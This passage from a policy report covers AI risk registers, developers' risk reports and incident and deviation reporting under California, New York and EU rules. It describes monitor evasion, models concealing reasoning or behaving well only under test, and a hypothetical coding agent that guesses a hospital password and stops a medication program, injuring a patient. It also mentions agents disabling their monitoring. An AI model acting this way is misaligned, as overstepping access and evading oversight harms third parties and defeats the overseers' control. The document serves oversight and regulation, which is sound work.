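Many companies score the risks in a register by multiplying likelihood by severity. If a warehouse has two forklift accidents a year and each costs $20,000, the expected loss is $40,000 a year, which the owner can compare with the price of better training. The method works here because forklift accidents happen often enough to count.

Test runs are a poor way to estimate the likelihood of catastrophes involving frontier models. If *n* runs produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so a developer would need about three million clean runs to show a rate below one in a million. Even then, the result would hold only if the tests resembled real use, and some models can detect that they are being tested. No number of runs could establish the likelihood of attacks by people, because that depends on who gains access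 to the model and what they want.

Severity is also hard to score. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would seem to be infinite. Multiplying it by any probability above zero would then give an infinite score, and a safeguard that made the catastrophe a thousand times less likely would not lower it. Scales from one to five avoid infinite scores, but they rank a trivial fault that is almost certain to happen (likelihood 5 × severity 1) equal to a catastrophe that is very unlikely (likelihood 1 × severity 5).

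A finite estimate can be almost as unhelpful. Suppose experts put the yearly chance of an event that kills 10,000 people between one in 10,000 and one in 10 million. The expected number of deaths per year is then between 1 and 0.001. A single score from the middle of that range would look precise but be of little use to the regulator.

Developers mostly use capability thresholds, which require a company to apply a specified level of protection once a model can do a specified dangerous thing. Feakins and colleagues compare Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels to the safety integrity levels of industrial engineering, which set how much a protective system must reduce a risk. The comparison is only partial, because the engineering levels are usually based on industry-wide standards, while each AI company defines its own levels. With a threshold, a company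 doesn't have to guess how often somebody will attempt an attack, but the threshold doesn't measure the risk that remains once the protections are in place.

Under another test, from British safety regulation, a company must reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", and may stop when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The test requires the company to record the options it considered and rejected, and this record would be valuable in a risk report.

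Delaney and colleagues say the developer should argue that using a model internally adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI systems and other tools. This comparative standard is easier to test than an absolute probability, because the developer can run the same tasks on the internal model and a public one. But it has the same weakness as their scope test, since the baseline rises whenever companies release more dangerous models. Charnock and colleagues warn of a related abuse, in which a company excuses its internal governance by pointing to competitors with weaker rules. A developer that relies on marginal risk in its report should therefore also state how dangerous the baseline is.

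### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues organise the whole report as a safety case with two arguments, one about a model that misbehaves on its own initiative and one about employees or contractors who misuse, steal or tamper with a model. In each argument, the developer presents evidence on means, motive and opportunity.

| | Misbehaving model | Malicious insider |
|---|---|---|
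| Means | Test scores, contribution to the company's AI research, ability to hide its reasoning | Help with dangerous tasks beyond what public models give; how well the model resists attempts to get around its refusals |
| Motive | Behaviour when it seems to be unwatched, cheating on tasks, observed misbehaviour | Background checks, security violations, number of people flagged as a concern |
| Opportunity | Permissions, human review, results of attempts to defeat the monitoring | Number of people with each kind of access, logging, barriers to copying or altering the model |

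Arguments that a model lacks the means to cause harm become outdated soonest, because models keep improving. A company that considers a model safe because it can't write good attack code will need a new argument within a few versions. Arguments that a model lacks the opportunity last longer if the company keeps testing its controls by attacking them. In the long run, Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most, since a very capable model with wide access would have both the means and the opportunity. Motive is also the hardest to measure, because models sometimes behave well only while they are being trained or tested.

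Several of the proposed indicators are concrete. For AI research, a developer could report how much computing power went to experiments that models designed and how much to experiments that people designed. For monitoring, it could report what fraction of known bad behaviour the monitor catches and how often it raises a false alarm. To obtain the monitoring figures, some developers deliberately train models to sabotage or deceive, known as "model organisms", and check whether the monitor detects them. Anthropic described such tests in its February 2026 report.

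The threshold for reporting observed misbehaviour is set low so that reports include warning signs before anyone has confirmed a dangerous motive. Developers should also discuss serious misbehaviour in other companies' models and explain why they don't expect it in their own. This is sensible because companies train their models in broadly similar ways.

Many monitors read the text in which a model reasons through a problem, so training that penalises suspicious text could teach the model to hide its reasoning. Delaney and colleagues cite at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained against this written reasoning, affecting Mythos Preview and two other models. A report that relies on such reasoning as evidence should disclose any error of this kind beside the test results, because it affects how strong the evidence is.

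The guide also says that the report should include the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusion, state how uncertain the evidence is, and explain any omission. For example, METR disclosed that it skipped certain sabotage tests of GPT-5 because the model was not capable enough for them to be informative. Without such an explanation, a regulator can't tell an unnecessary test from one that the company forgot or preferred not to run.

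The demand for counterarguments addresses a real weakness of safety cases. Feakins and colleagues report an objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A team asked to show that a system is acceptable will tend to look for reasons that it is. Writing down the best counterarguments helps somewhat, but the same team chooses which ones count as the best.

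Evidence about insider threats goes in a confidential annex, because details of vetting and monitoring would help a malicious employee. The guide leaves out attacks by outside hackers acting alone and ordinary mistakes by models not capable enough for a task. A company's register should still include both, since either could cause a catastrophe without any bad motive inside the company.

### Fifteen questions about internal models

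Charnock and colleagues propose a questionnaire instead of a structured argument. It has fifteen questions in four categories:

- Capabilities: how internal models relate to public ones, how they score on a few tests of AI research ability, what share of the company's internal computing they use, and where their abilities differ sharply from those of public models.
- Usage: what tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
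- Safety mitigations: what safeguards are in place, how the company has tried to defeat them, and how the models score on tests of misaligned behaviour and of how easily people can monitor them.
- Governance: which uses the company prohibits, what rules apply to staff, what behaviour it watches for and how it would respond, how it updates its practices, and who has access.

If a company won't answer everything, one proposal is to start with four items chosen for their high value and low burden: the behaviour the company watches for and its planned response, the differences in capability from public models, the safeguards, and the share of training changes that a human expert reviews. The share reviewed is probably the most informative, because a regulator can track it from quarter to quarter. If it fell from 90% to 40%, the company would be trusting its models with far more of these changes,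 even if their test scores stayed the same.

Some of the answers are commercially sensitive. A sudden rise in the computing power a company gives its internal models could reveal a new project, and rivals might speed up their own research. Charnock and colleagues would let companies publish rough or normalised figures and give the details to regulators or trusted outside experts. They expect most of the cost to come at the beginning, when a company has to inventory its internal models. That inventory would also be the natural starting point for a register.

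None of the fifteen questions is directly about what has gone wrong. Charnock and colleagues say elsewhere that disclosing recent incidents would be useful, but a company could complete the questionnaire by describing its monitoring and planned responses without mentioning that the monitoring had failed. Delaney and colleagues cover incidents better, because they list observed misbehaviour and security breaches as evidence. However, questionnaires are easier to compare across companies, because every company answers the same questions, while a safety case can take a different form each time. A regulator would do well to require answers to the fixed questions as a short opening section, followed by the safety case.

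### Anthropic's published reports

Anthropic has published the most developed periodic reports, beginning with a trial run in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk of misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of autonomous actions that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In February 2026 Anthropic published its first full Risk Report, which covered several kinds of catastrophic risk. A chapter of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the current rules for the reports' scope, contents, redactions and external review.

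Anthropic's latest *Risk Report* (August 2026) runs to 186 pages. It rates the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. The rating for automated AI research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less confident in it because the models had reached the top of the best task-based tests. Readers can see these changes because the company kept roughly the same categories and words.

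Most of the misalignment chapter is argument. It has eight numbered claims, and the central ones deal with misalignment Anthropic already knows about, unknown misalignment that appears only in certain situations, and unknown misalignment that appears throughout a model's behaviour.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's claim about the danger | Anthropic's claim about safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely to prevent catastrophe |
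| Unknown, in certain situations | Expected harm is low | Likely to prevent catastrophe |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe |

The safeguards are the weakest part of the argument about pervasive misalignment, so the argument depends almost entirely on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist. Anthropic supports this claim with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, its review of how it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they can support "very unlikely" if they are reasonably independent. A model that was good at concealing its aims could undermine several of them at once, since both the tests and the experience with earlier models rely on noticing bad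 behaviour. The argument therefore also depends heavily on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

Verbal ratings also make such chains hard to check. If "unlikely" can mean anything from 5% to 30%, the chance of two independent unlikely things both happening is between 0.25% and 9%, a 36-fold difference. Giving a numerical range for each phrase would show how uncertain the combined estimate is, though it would not make the judgements more accurate.

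Anthropic comes fairly close to what Delaney and colleagues recommend on counterarguments. In a section on limitations, it considers that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that dangerous tendencies might appear suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. It also includes a review of the assessment written by its own model, Claude. The review may catch errors of logic, but it is hardly independent evidence about whether Claude is trustworthy.

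The numbers mainly describe particular safeguards and lapses, such as the 133 million unscreened exchanges, and there is no overall probability of catastrophe. The clearest omission is a chapter on offensive cyber capabilities, which get no rating of their own because they are not among the threat models in Anthropic's policy. This is a large gap, since the company's best-known model of 2026 was dangerous mainly because of its hacking skills. Defences against insiders are another weak point. Anthropic acknowledged in February that stopping sophisticated insiders would take more security investment than it had yet made.

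In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi dropped an initial scepticism about these documents because Anthropic disclosed alarming mistakes that it did not have to reveal. This counts in the company's favour, but a rival with the same mistakes and a shorter report would look safer. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August chapter on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from Anthropic's internal version.

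## Incident logs and incident reports

A risk report describes what could go wrong with a company's models. When an incident occurs, the developer has to notice it, record what happened, work out whether the law requires a report, and correct any report it files as the facts change. A hypothetical incident in March 2027, with the laws of California and New York both in force, illustrates these steps.

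The hypothetical developer from the earlier sections now sells the model behind its coding agent in the United States and Europe. On Monday 1 March, the agent is running a slow job in a test network and looks for spare computing power. It finds an internet connection that should have been closed, guesses the password of a server at a Belgian hospital, and stops several programs there to free memory, including one that passes medication orders to the wards. A nurse works from an outdated order, and a patient gets the wrong dose and needs a week of intensive care.

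The developer learns about this in stages:

- **Wednesday 3 March:** A program that checks network traffic flags the connection. An engineer stops the agent and opens an entry in the incident log.
- **Thursday 4 March:** The security team finds that the agent logged in to the hospital's server, and telephones the hospital.
- **Monday 8 March, 11:00:** The hospital tells the company about the patient.
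- **Friday 12 March:** The company's incident panel concludes that the agent caused the injury.

### What goes in the log

On 3 March the engineer knows only that the agent contacted an outside address. She should open the entry anyway, because evidence disappears. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission reasons that early signs of an incident are often scattered, and that systems may have overwritten them by the time a company knows it has a problem. Companies therefore have to record routine activity before any incident.

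A useful entry contains:

- **Times:** when the event began and ended, when somebody noticed it, when the company connected it to its model, and when it first suspected harm.
- **The system:** the model version, its instructions, tools and permissions, and the safeguards in place.
- **Evidence:** the original prompts, outputs and actions, with passwords and personal data under tighter access.
- **Harm:** who or what the event affected, and whether the company has told them.
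- **Causes:** what led to the event, which safeguards failed, and what finally stopped it.
- **Response:** what the company did, who decided it, and what remains to be done.
- **Classification:** which legal definitions the company considered, and on what facts it decided.
- **Links:** the matching entry in the risk register and any deviation report.

The company needs to record several times for each event because the laws count their deadlines from different moments. It also needs to record what stopped the event. If the hospital's program had happened to restart before the next medication round, the patient would have escaped harm only by luck, but an entry that read "no harm" would look the same as one for an attempt that a safeguard had blocked.

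As in the risk register, staff should add corrections to an entry instead of overwriting it. Signatories of the EU Code must keep their incident documentation for at least five years.

The engineer should first find out whether the danger is continuing and who outside the company needs a warning. Legal classification can wait a few hours, but somebody has to revisit it whenever new facts arrive. In this case, the classification would change from "unexplained traffic" on 3 March to "unauthorised access" on 4 March and "injury" on 8 March. A company that logged only harmful events would have had no 3 March entry to update.

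Before the state laws, companies published little about how they handled incidents. In a comparison from late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, though OpenAI told the institute that it had escalation thresholds and staff on call. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, described a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster and at least one live drill.

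Minor events are also worth logging because they are much more common than serious ones, so a change in their rate can be detected sooner. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. It also cites an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. At that ratio, a developer with one harmful incident every five years would have about 15 near misses a quarter. A jump to 30 would almost certainly be more than chance, whereas it would take decades to confirm that the rate of harmful incidents had doubled. Nobody knows the true ratio for AI, and a jump could also mean that the company had become better at noticing near misses.

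### The four kinds of critical safety incident

California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four things, and New York's amended law uses the same list:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
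4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The hospital incident fits the third kind, for which one injured patient is enough. If no patient had been injured, the incident would probably have fit none of the kinds, and the developer would not have had to send either state an incident report, even though the agent would still have left the test network, guessed the password and shut down the programs.

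Other serious events fall outside the list. If a foreign intelligence service stole a complete set of weights, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident unless it led to death or injury. A cyberattack that a model carried out by itself, costing $900 million and injuring nobody, would fall below the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic risk and would not meet the injury requirement for loss of control. As background to the industry's own reporting proposal, Cybersecurity Dive cites OpenAI and Anthropic models that escaped their test environments and hacked other companies in 2026. Those models are not known to have injured anyone.

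Only the fourth kind requires no harm, but it has several conditions. In the first section's example, the coding agent subverted its monitoring, but it is doubtful whether it deceived anyone. If it had also written false records to make the monitoring appear to be running, the deception would be clear. The developer would still have to decide whether the episode showed "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and a company that preferred not to report could easily find a reason to decide that it didn't.

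Evidence from other industries suggests that companies use such loopholes. Wei and Heim describe car manufacturers that answered a US regulator's unclear demands for defect documents by denying that the defects existed or affected safety. In one case, the manufacturer later recalled cars for the same problem. Wei and Heim also cite research on state laws that exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification. Companies used the exemption even when the thief had also taken the encryption key, and states that closed the loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

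The report on a qualifying event can be very short. California's form has only four fields, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and any link to internal use. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the same four for New York.

For the hospital incident, the developer could write that on 1 March an agent in internal use broke into a hospital server and stopped a program, that a patient received the wrong dose, and that this was a loss of control causing bodily injury. The form has no separate field for the model's name, the cause, the company's response or the chance of a repeat. California allows but does not require developers to amend their reports when they learn more, so the state might never receive the results of the investigation.

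### The European definition and report

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act sets no minimum number of victims or amount of damage.

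The Code of Practice also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights by an outsider or by the model itself. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not list such breaches, and the Code's glossary gives precedence to the Act's definitions. A company could therefore argue that a breach with no further consequences is not a serious incident, though it would be ignoring a deadline it agreed to when it signed the Code.

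Commitment 9 of the Code, available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists nine items for a serious incident report. The first seven belong in the initial report:

1. the start and end dates;
2. the harm and the people affected;
3. the chain of events;
4. the model involved;
5. the available material on the model's involvement;
6. the company's response, done or planned;
7. what the company recommends that the authorities do.

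The other two are an analysis of the root cause, including any safeguards that failed, and any related patterns from monitoring the model, such as data on near misses. If a company does not yet have some of the information, it must say so in the report.

The recommendation to the authorities could be the most useful item in the first few days. If the agent got in through a default password in the hospital's software, other hospitals might have the same weakness, and the developer could recommend that the authorities warn them. The item on patterns is much easier to complete if the developer has logged its near misses all along.

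In November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports. Its fields follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The Commission has also drafted guidance on serious incidents, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* notes that the guidance covers only "high-risk" systems, which have a separate reporting duty.

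### When the deadlines start

| Rule | What is due | Deadline | Counted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Report to Cal OES | 15 days | Discovery of the critical safety incident |
| California | Disclosure to an appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours | Discovery that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York | Report to DIGIT | 72 hours | A determination that an incident has occurred, or facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it has |
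| New York | Disclosure to an appropriate authority | 24 hours | Discovery of an imminent risk, as in California |
| EU Code | Initial report: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Awareness of the model's involvement |
| EU Code | Initial report: serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Awareness of the model's involvement |
| EU Code | Initial report: death | 10 days | Awareness of the model's involvement |
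| EU Code | Initial report: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | Awareness of the model's involvement |
| EU Code | Updates while the incident is unresolved | At least every four weeks | The initial report |
| EU Code | Final report | 60 days | Resolution of the incident |

The EU Code gives developers ten days to report a death and five to report a cybersecurity breach. The deadline for breaches is probably shorter because an attack may still be spreading and the authorities can help stop it.

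California's "discovery" could mean when a company learns of an event or when it realises that the event is a critical safety incident. In New York, however, facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred are enough to start the reporting period, so a developer cannot postpone the deadline by delaying its formal conclusion. Under the EU Code, a signatory must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm, even without proof.

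Suppose the company files its first European report about the hospital incident on the last permitted day and resolves the incident on 20 April.

| Report | Due | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU initial report | 9 March | The company connected its agent to the breach on 4 March |
| New York report | 11 March, 11:00 | The hospital's call on 8 March gave grounds for a reasonable belief |
| California report | 23 March | The company learned of the injury on 8 March |
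| EU update | 6 April | Four weeks after the initial report |
| EU final report | 19 June | 60 days after resolution |

The European report is due first because Europe requires the company to report the break-in itself. New York's deadline is shorter, at 72 hours compared with the Code's five days, but it does not begin until the company learns that somebody was hurt. If the hospital had taken a month to connect the patient's injury to the stopped program, both state reports would have come about a month later.

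In California, the company might argue that it discovered the incident only when its panel reached a conclusion on 12 March, which would move the deadline to 27 March. It would gain little from this, since New York would have had the company's report for two weeks by then.

The 24-hour rule does not apply here, because the engineer had stopped the agent before anyone at the company knew of the injury. The rule might also not apply in a more dangerous case, in which the engineer found the agent still controlling the server on 3 March, with patients at risk but nobody hurt yet. Read literally, the rule covers only a *critical safety incident* that poses an imminent risk, and loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only after it causes death or injury. This part of the law would therefore not clearly require the company to call anyone, although any sensible company would call the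 hospital at once.

Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the company has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The company decides when it has done this, and the Code sets no deadline. But the company must provide an update every four weeks until then, which gives it a reason to finish.

### Proposals for wider reporting

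Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They identified seven choices that designers of a reporting system must make. The table applies these to the state laws, the EU Code and two proposals from 2026, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) and a bill in the House of Representatives.

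| Design choice | California and New York | EU Code | SAFE draft | House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Mainly accountability | Accountability and learning | Learning | Early warning for the government |
| Who reports to whom | Developers and the public to a state office | Signatories to the AI Office and national authorities | Developers, users of models, cloud firms and others to an industry exchange | Designated developers to the Secretary of Commerce |
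| Type of incident | Safety, and some security | Safety, security and rights | Security | Safety and security |
| How far the risk has gone | Mostly actual harm | Actual harm, with near misses as context | Actual harm and some near misses | Dangerous capabilities, near misses and actual harm |
| Enforcement | Mandatory | Voluntary code for meeting a legal duty | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Anonymity | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential |
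| What follows a report | Official review, possible penalties | Official review, possible further demands | Joint analysis and recommendations | Action against the danger, alerts to Congress |

Wei and Heim's main finding is that the first choice limits the others. A system for learning depends on people volunteering mistakes that a system for accountability has to be able to punish. Few systems manage both, and industries that want both often run separate systems. Wei and Heim also favour collecting reports from many kinds of people. Employees of the US air traffic organisation submitted only 7% of the reports in a federal database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, but added information to another 7% that others had also reported. In the hospital example, the hospital knew about the patient a week before the developer did.

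In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents, with 29 criteria for describing an incident so that records from different countries are comparable. Each country decides who must report and when. *When it comes to AI incidents*, an article on the OECD's site, reports that the standards bodies ETSI and ISO are considering building on the framework, but criticises it for collecting too little information about cybersecurity. If a traffic camera misreads the writing on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, investigators need to know how the system failed. If an attacker caused the failure, they also need to know which weakness the attacker used and who else's systems have it.

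The Open Secure AI Alliance, whose more than 100 member organisations include Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, published its draft of SAFE on 4 August 2026. In the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), the alliance presents SAFE as a confidential way to learn from security incidents and near misses without assigning blame. Members would report any case where an AI system entered a third party's system without authorisation, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after the AI system's operator suspected it had no permission.

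Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes a rule from the draft: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A company would have to report a break-in even if its model broke in because it mistook the real system for a simulation. Members would send a confidential first report within four business days, publish preliminary facts within 30 days where appropriate, and report on repairs within 90. They would also preserve prompts and records of the agent's actions, permissions and credentials. An Nvidia executive compared the software through which an agent acts to an aircraft's flight recorder.

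Under SAFE, the break-in at the hospital would be reportable even if no patient was injured. Cybersecurity Dive notes that OpenAI and Anthropic do not belong to the alliance. This is the main weakness, because the exchange might receive few reports from the companies with the most capable models.

**The House bill.** Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) on 25 June. According to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), it went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models and developers it covers. A developer would have seven days to report after it knew, or reasonably believed, that one of the following had occurred:

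- a model behaved as if it was trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access;
- someone stole model weights or made a credible attempt to, or a model tried to copy its own weights out;
- a model showed capabilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
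- a model showed, unprompted, that it could greatly speed up AI research, with serious implications for security;
- one of these incidents or harms was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk, but only luck or some other circumstance unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented it.

None of these requires an injury. The bill excludes misbehaviour that appears only in a test designed to provoke it, unless the test suggests that the model would behave the same way in real use. The developer would describe the incident, how it was discovered, any known causes or failed safeguards, and what it implies for security or public safety. Unlike in California, the developer would have to send further reports as new material information emerged.

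The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a broader bill from July, would also put less weight on actual harm. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm, and the bill shortens an earlier draft's deadline from 15 days to 72 hours.

### Should developers have to report near misses?

The argument for reporting incidents that hurt no one is that governments could then act before someone is hurt. The agent that switched off its monitoring in April 2026 gave warning of the hospital break-in by another agent eleven months later. Both agents were looking for a way to finish a slow job, and both used a password that nobody had given them. A regulator with a report of the first incident could have asked whether the agent could reach other systems. Several developers might also have seen the same behaviour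 once each, and only a body that received all their reports could recognise the pattern.

Aviation is the usual model for incident reporting. Pilots, controllers and others have sent more than two million reports to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1975. NASA runs the system, and people trust it with reports of their mistakes because it does not regulate airlines. American railways copied the system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because developers compete intensely and already share little about their models.

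The objections concern the number of reports and the work they would require. At its original test rate of 3 attempts per 1,000 runs, the coding agent would try to switch off its monitoring about 150 times in a quarter with 50,000 tasks. The House bill's clause on getting around safeguards could make each attempt reportable. If each report took four hours to investigate and write, the total would be 600 hours, more than one full-time employee works in a quarter. The government would receive almost twelve reports a week about one agent at one company, nearly all describing attempts that the safeguards had blocked.

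Penalties could further increase the number of reports. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report. If the same rule covered near misses, a cautious lawyer would advise the company to report everything, since an unnecessary report costs little compared with a fine. Wei and Heim warn that too low a threshold can inundate reporting systems. The number of reports would also depend heavily on how a near miss is defined. The EU Code defines it as any situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, which could cover much of a security team's routine work.

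Requiring reports of only the worst events would limit the burden of reporting. An advocate quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and leave near misses to voluntary reporting. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), a body of leading AI developers, also wants to separate formal incident reports from routine sharing of safety information, arguing that confusing the two could produce rules that are badly scoped and hard to enforce. This is a fair criticism of using a single system for everything, but the railways' experience suggests that purely voluntary reporting could miss most companies, and companies have less reason to take part the more they have to hide.

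A better compromise would require prompt reports of a few kinds of near miss that a company can recognise without much judgement. Three candidates are a model entering an outside system without permission, a model disabling its monitoring in real use, and a credible attempt to steal weights. An investigator could later check specific facts about each of these in the logs. Developers could report other near misses as totals in their quarterly summaries. The Code already lets signatories combine similar serious incidents in one report, and the House bill directs the Secretary to minimise duplication, so grouping near misses would be consistent with both.

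In the example, the company would have described the successful shutdown of monitoring in April 2026 in its own report, and summarized the blocked attempts in one line giving how many there were and the number of tasks. If the rate of blocked attempts then rose from 3 to 9 per 1,000 tasks, the regulator would see the change without reading hundreds of separate reports.

Few governments are set up to receive such reports yet. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

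## Reporting departures from a developer's own safety rules

Unlike an incident report, which describes an event, a deviation report describes how a developer departed from its own rules. If a developer's framework requires a sabotage test before staff use any new model, and the team skips the test, the company has deviated from its framework even if the model then behaves perfectly. An incident can also occur without a deviation. This would be true of the patient's harm in the hospital example if the developer had no rule about closing its test network's outside connections.

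Deviations matter even when they cause no harm, because a company usually rates its risks on the assumption that its staff follow its framework. The low rating for the hypothetical coding agent depended partly on engineers reading the monitoring flags. On the April days when nobody read them, the risk was higher than the register showed, regardless of what the agent did.

### Exceptions, breaches and changed rules

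A planned exception is a departure that someone with authority approves in advance. For example, the hypothetical developer might need to switch off its flagging program for two hours to repair it. The head of infrastructure security approves this, stops the agent during the repair and sets a time to turn the program back on. If the framework allows exceptions and names who can approve them, the developer has followed its rules. It should still record the exception, because ten in a quarter would suggest that the rule no longer describes what the developer does. If the framework has no exception clause, the developer has deliberately broken the rule, even with approval.

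An accidental breach, such as the flag left unopened from 9 to 14 April, is unplanned, so the company has no substitute safeguard in place during the breach and has to work out afterwards how long it lasted.

A change to the rule applies only from its effective date. If the company replaces "within a day" with "within a week" on 20 April, the flag from 9 April still counts as late under the rule in force at the time.

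### What the report should contain

A deviation report needs seven items:

- **Requirement:** the exact wording of the rule, in the version that applied on the day.
- **Conduct:** what the company did instead, and whether anyone had approved it.
- **Dates:** when the deviation began, when somebody found it and when it ended.
- **Reliance:** which decisions and risk ratings assumed that the company had followed the rule.
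- **Cause:** why it happened and why nobody noticed sooner.
- **Correction:** what the company has repaired, and what it will change to prevent a repeat.
- **Similar cases:** where else the company looked, how, and what it found.

The version matters because frameworks change quickly. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

Tracing which later decisions relied on the rule having been followed is probably the most work. Suppose a team skipped a test in January, and the company gave the agent wider access in March, believing that the agent had passed. If the team runs the test in May and the agent fails, somebody must also reconsider the access.

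The search for similar cases shows whether the company has found one mistake or a pattern. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) describes an unusually large search, covering about 481 million records of model activity. Anthropic found four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations, which a report on only one of them might have missed. Stating how much material the company searched helps a regulator judge a claim that there were no other cases.

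### Precedents in nuclear power and biological products

American nuclear plants operate under technical specifications, the part of the licence that sets requirements such as how many backup pumps must work and how often staff must test them. If a plant operates in a way that its specifications prohibit, the operator must send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a licensee event report within 60 days of discovering it, even if nobody was at risk (10 CFR 50.73). The report must give dates, times and causes, assess the consequences for safety, describe the corrections and refer to known similar events at the same plant. The rule covers events that occurred up to three years before discovery, including emergencies in which the operator deliberately departed from the specifications.

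The rule does not require an operator to report a breach of a purely administrative specification, or a late test if the operator has since carried it out and the equipment passed. It also exempts a condition that a revised specification already allowed when the condition was discovered.

Makers of vaccines, blood products and other licensed biological products must report a deviation to the FDA within 45 days of getting information that reasonably suggests it occurred (21 CFR 600.14). The rule covers departures from manufacturing standards or product specifications that may affect a product's safety, purity or potency, if the company has already distributed the product. A company that ships vaccine after storing it too warm must report this even if nobody falls ill. If it catches the mistake before shipping, it only has to record the deviation internally.

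Both rules exempt trivial departures from reporting without making harm a condition for reporting the rest. For AI, reliance would be a better test than distribution, because a developer can use a model internally for months without distributing it. The developer would report a departure if it had used the model, or made a safety decision, on the assumption that it had followed the rule.

### Which AI rules require such a report

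Neither California nor New York requires large developers to report departures from their own safety frameworks, although both require them to follow those frameworks. The National Law Review's guide to New York's law lists six main duties, including transparency reports and quarterly summaries, but reporting a breach of the framework is not one of them.

The closest either state comes to requiring developers to report departures is one item in the transparency report. When a large developer releases a model, it must summarise the steps it took to fulfil its framework's requirements for that model. A reader who compared the summary with the framework might notice that a test was missing. But the developer does not have to point out the gap, and a model kept inside the company does not need a transparency report.

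The EU Code of Practice comes closer to requiring deviation reports. Under Measure 1.3, signatories must assess their own frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think their adherence has materially weakened. The assessment must list any instances of non-adherence since the last one, with the reasons and any corrective measures. But the Code's notification rule covers the framework and its updates, and it does not mention the assessment. The European AI Office might therefore have to ask for the list, and to do that it would first have to suspect non-adherence.

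A developer may also have more than one set of rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary, and the company addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator thezvi relays a complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, Anthropic could break a promise about internal use in its voluntary policy without breaching the legally enforceable framework.

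### Anthropic's process for possible non-compliance

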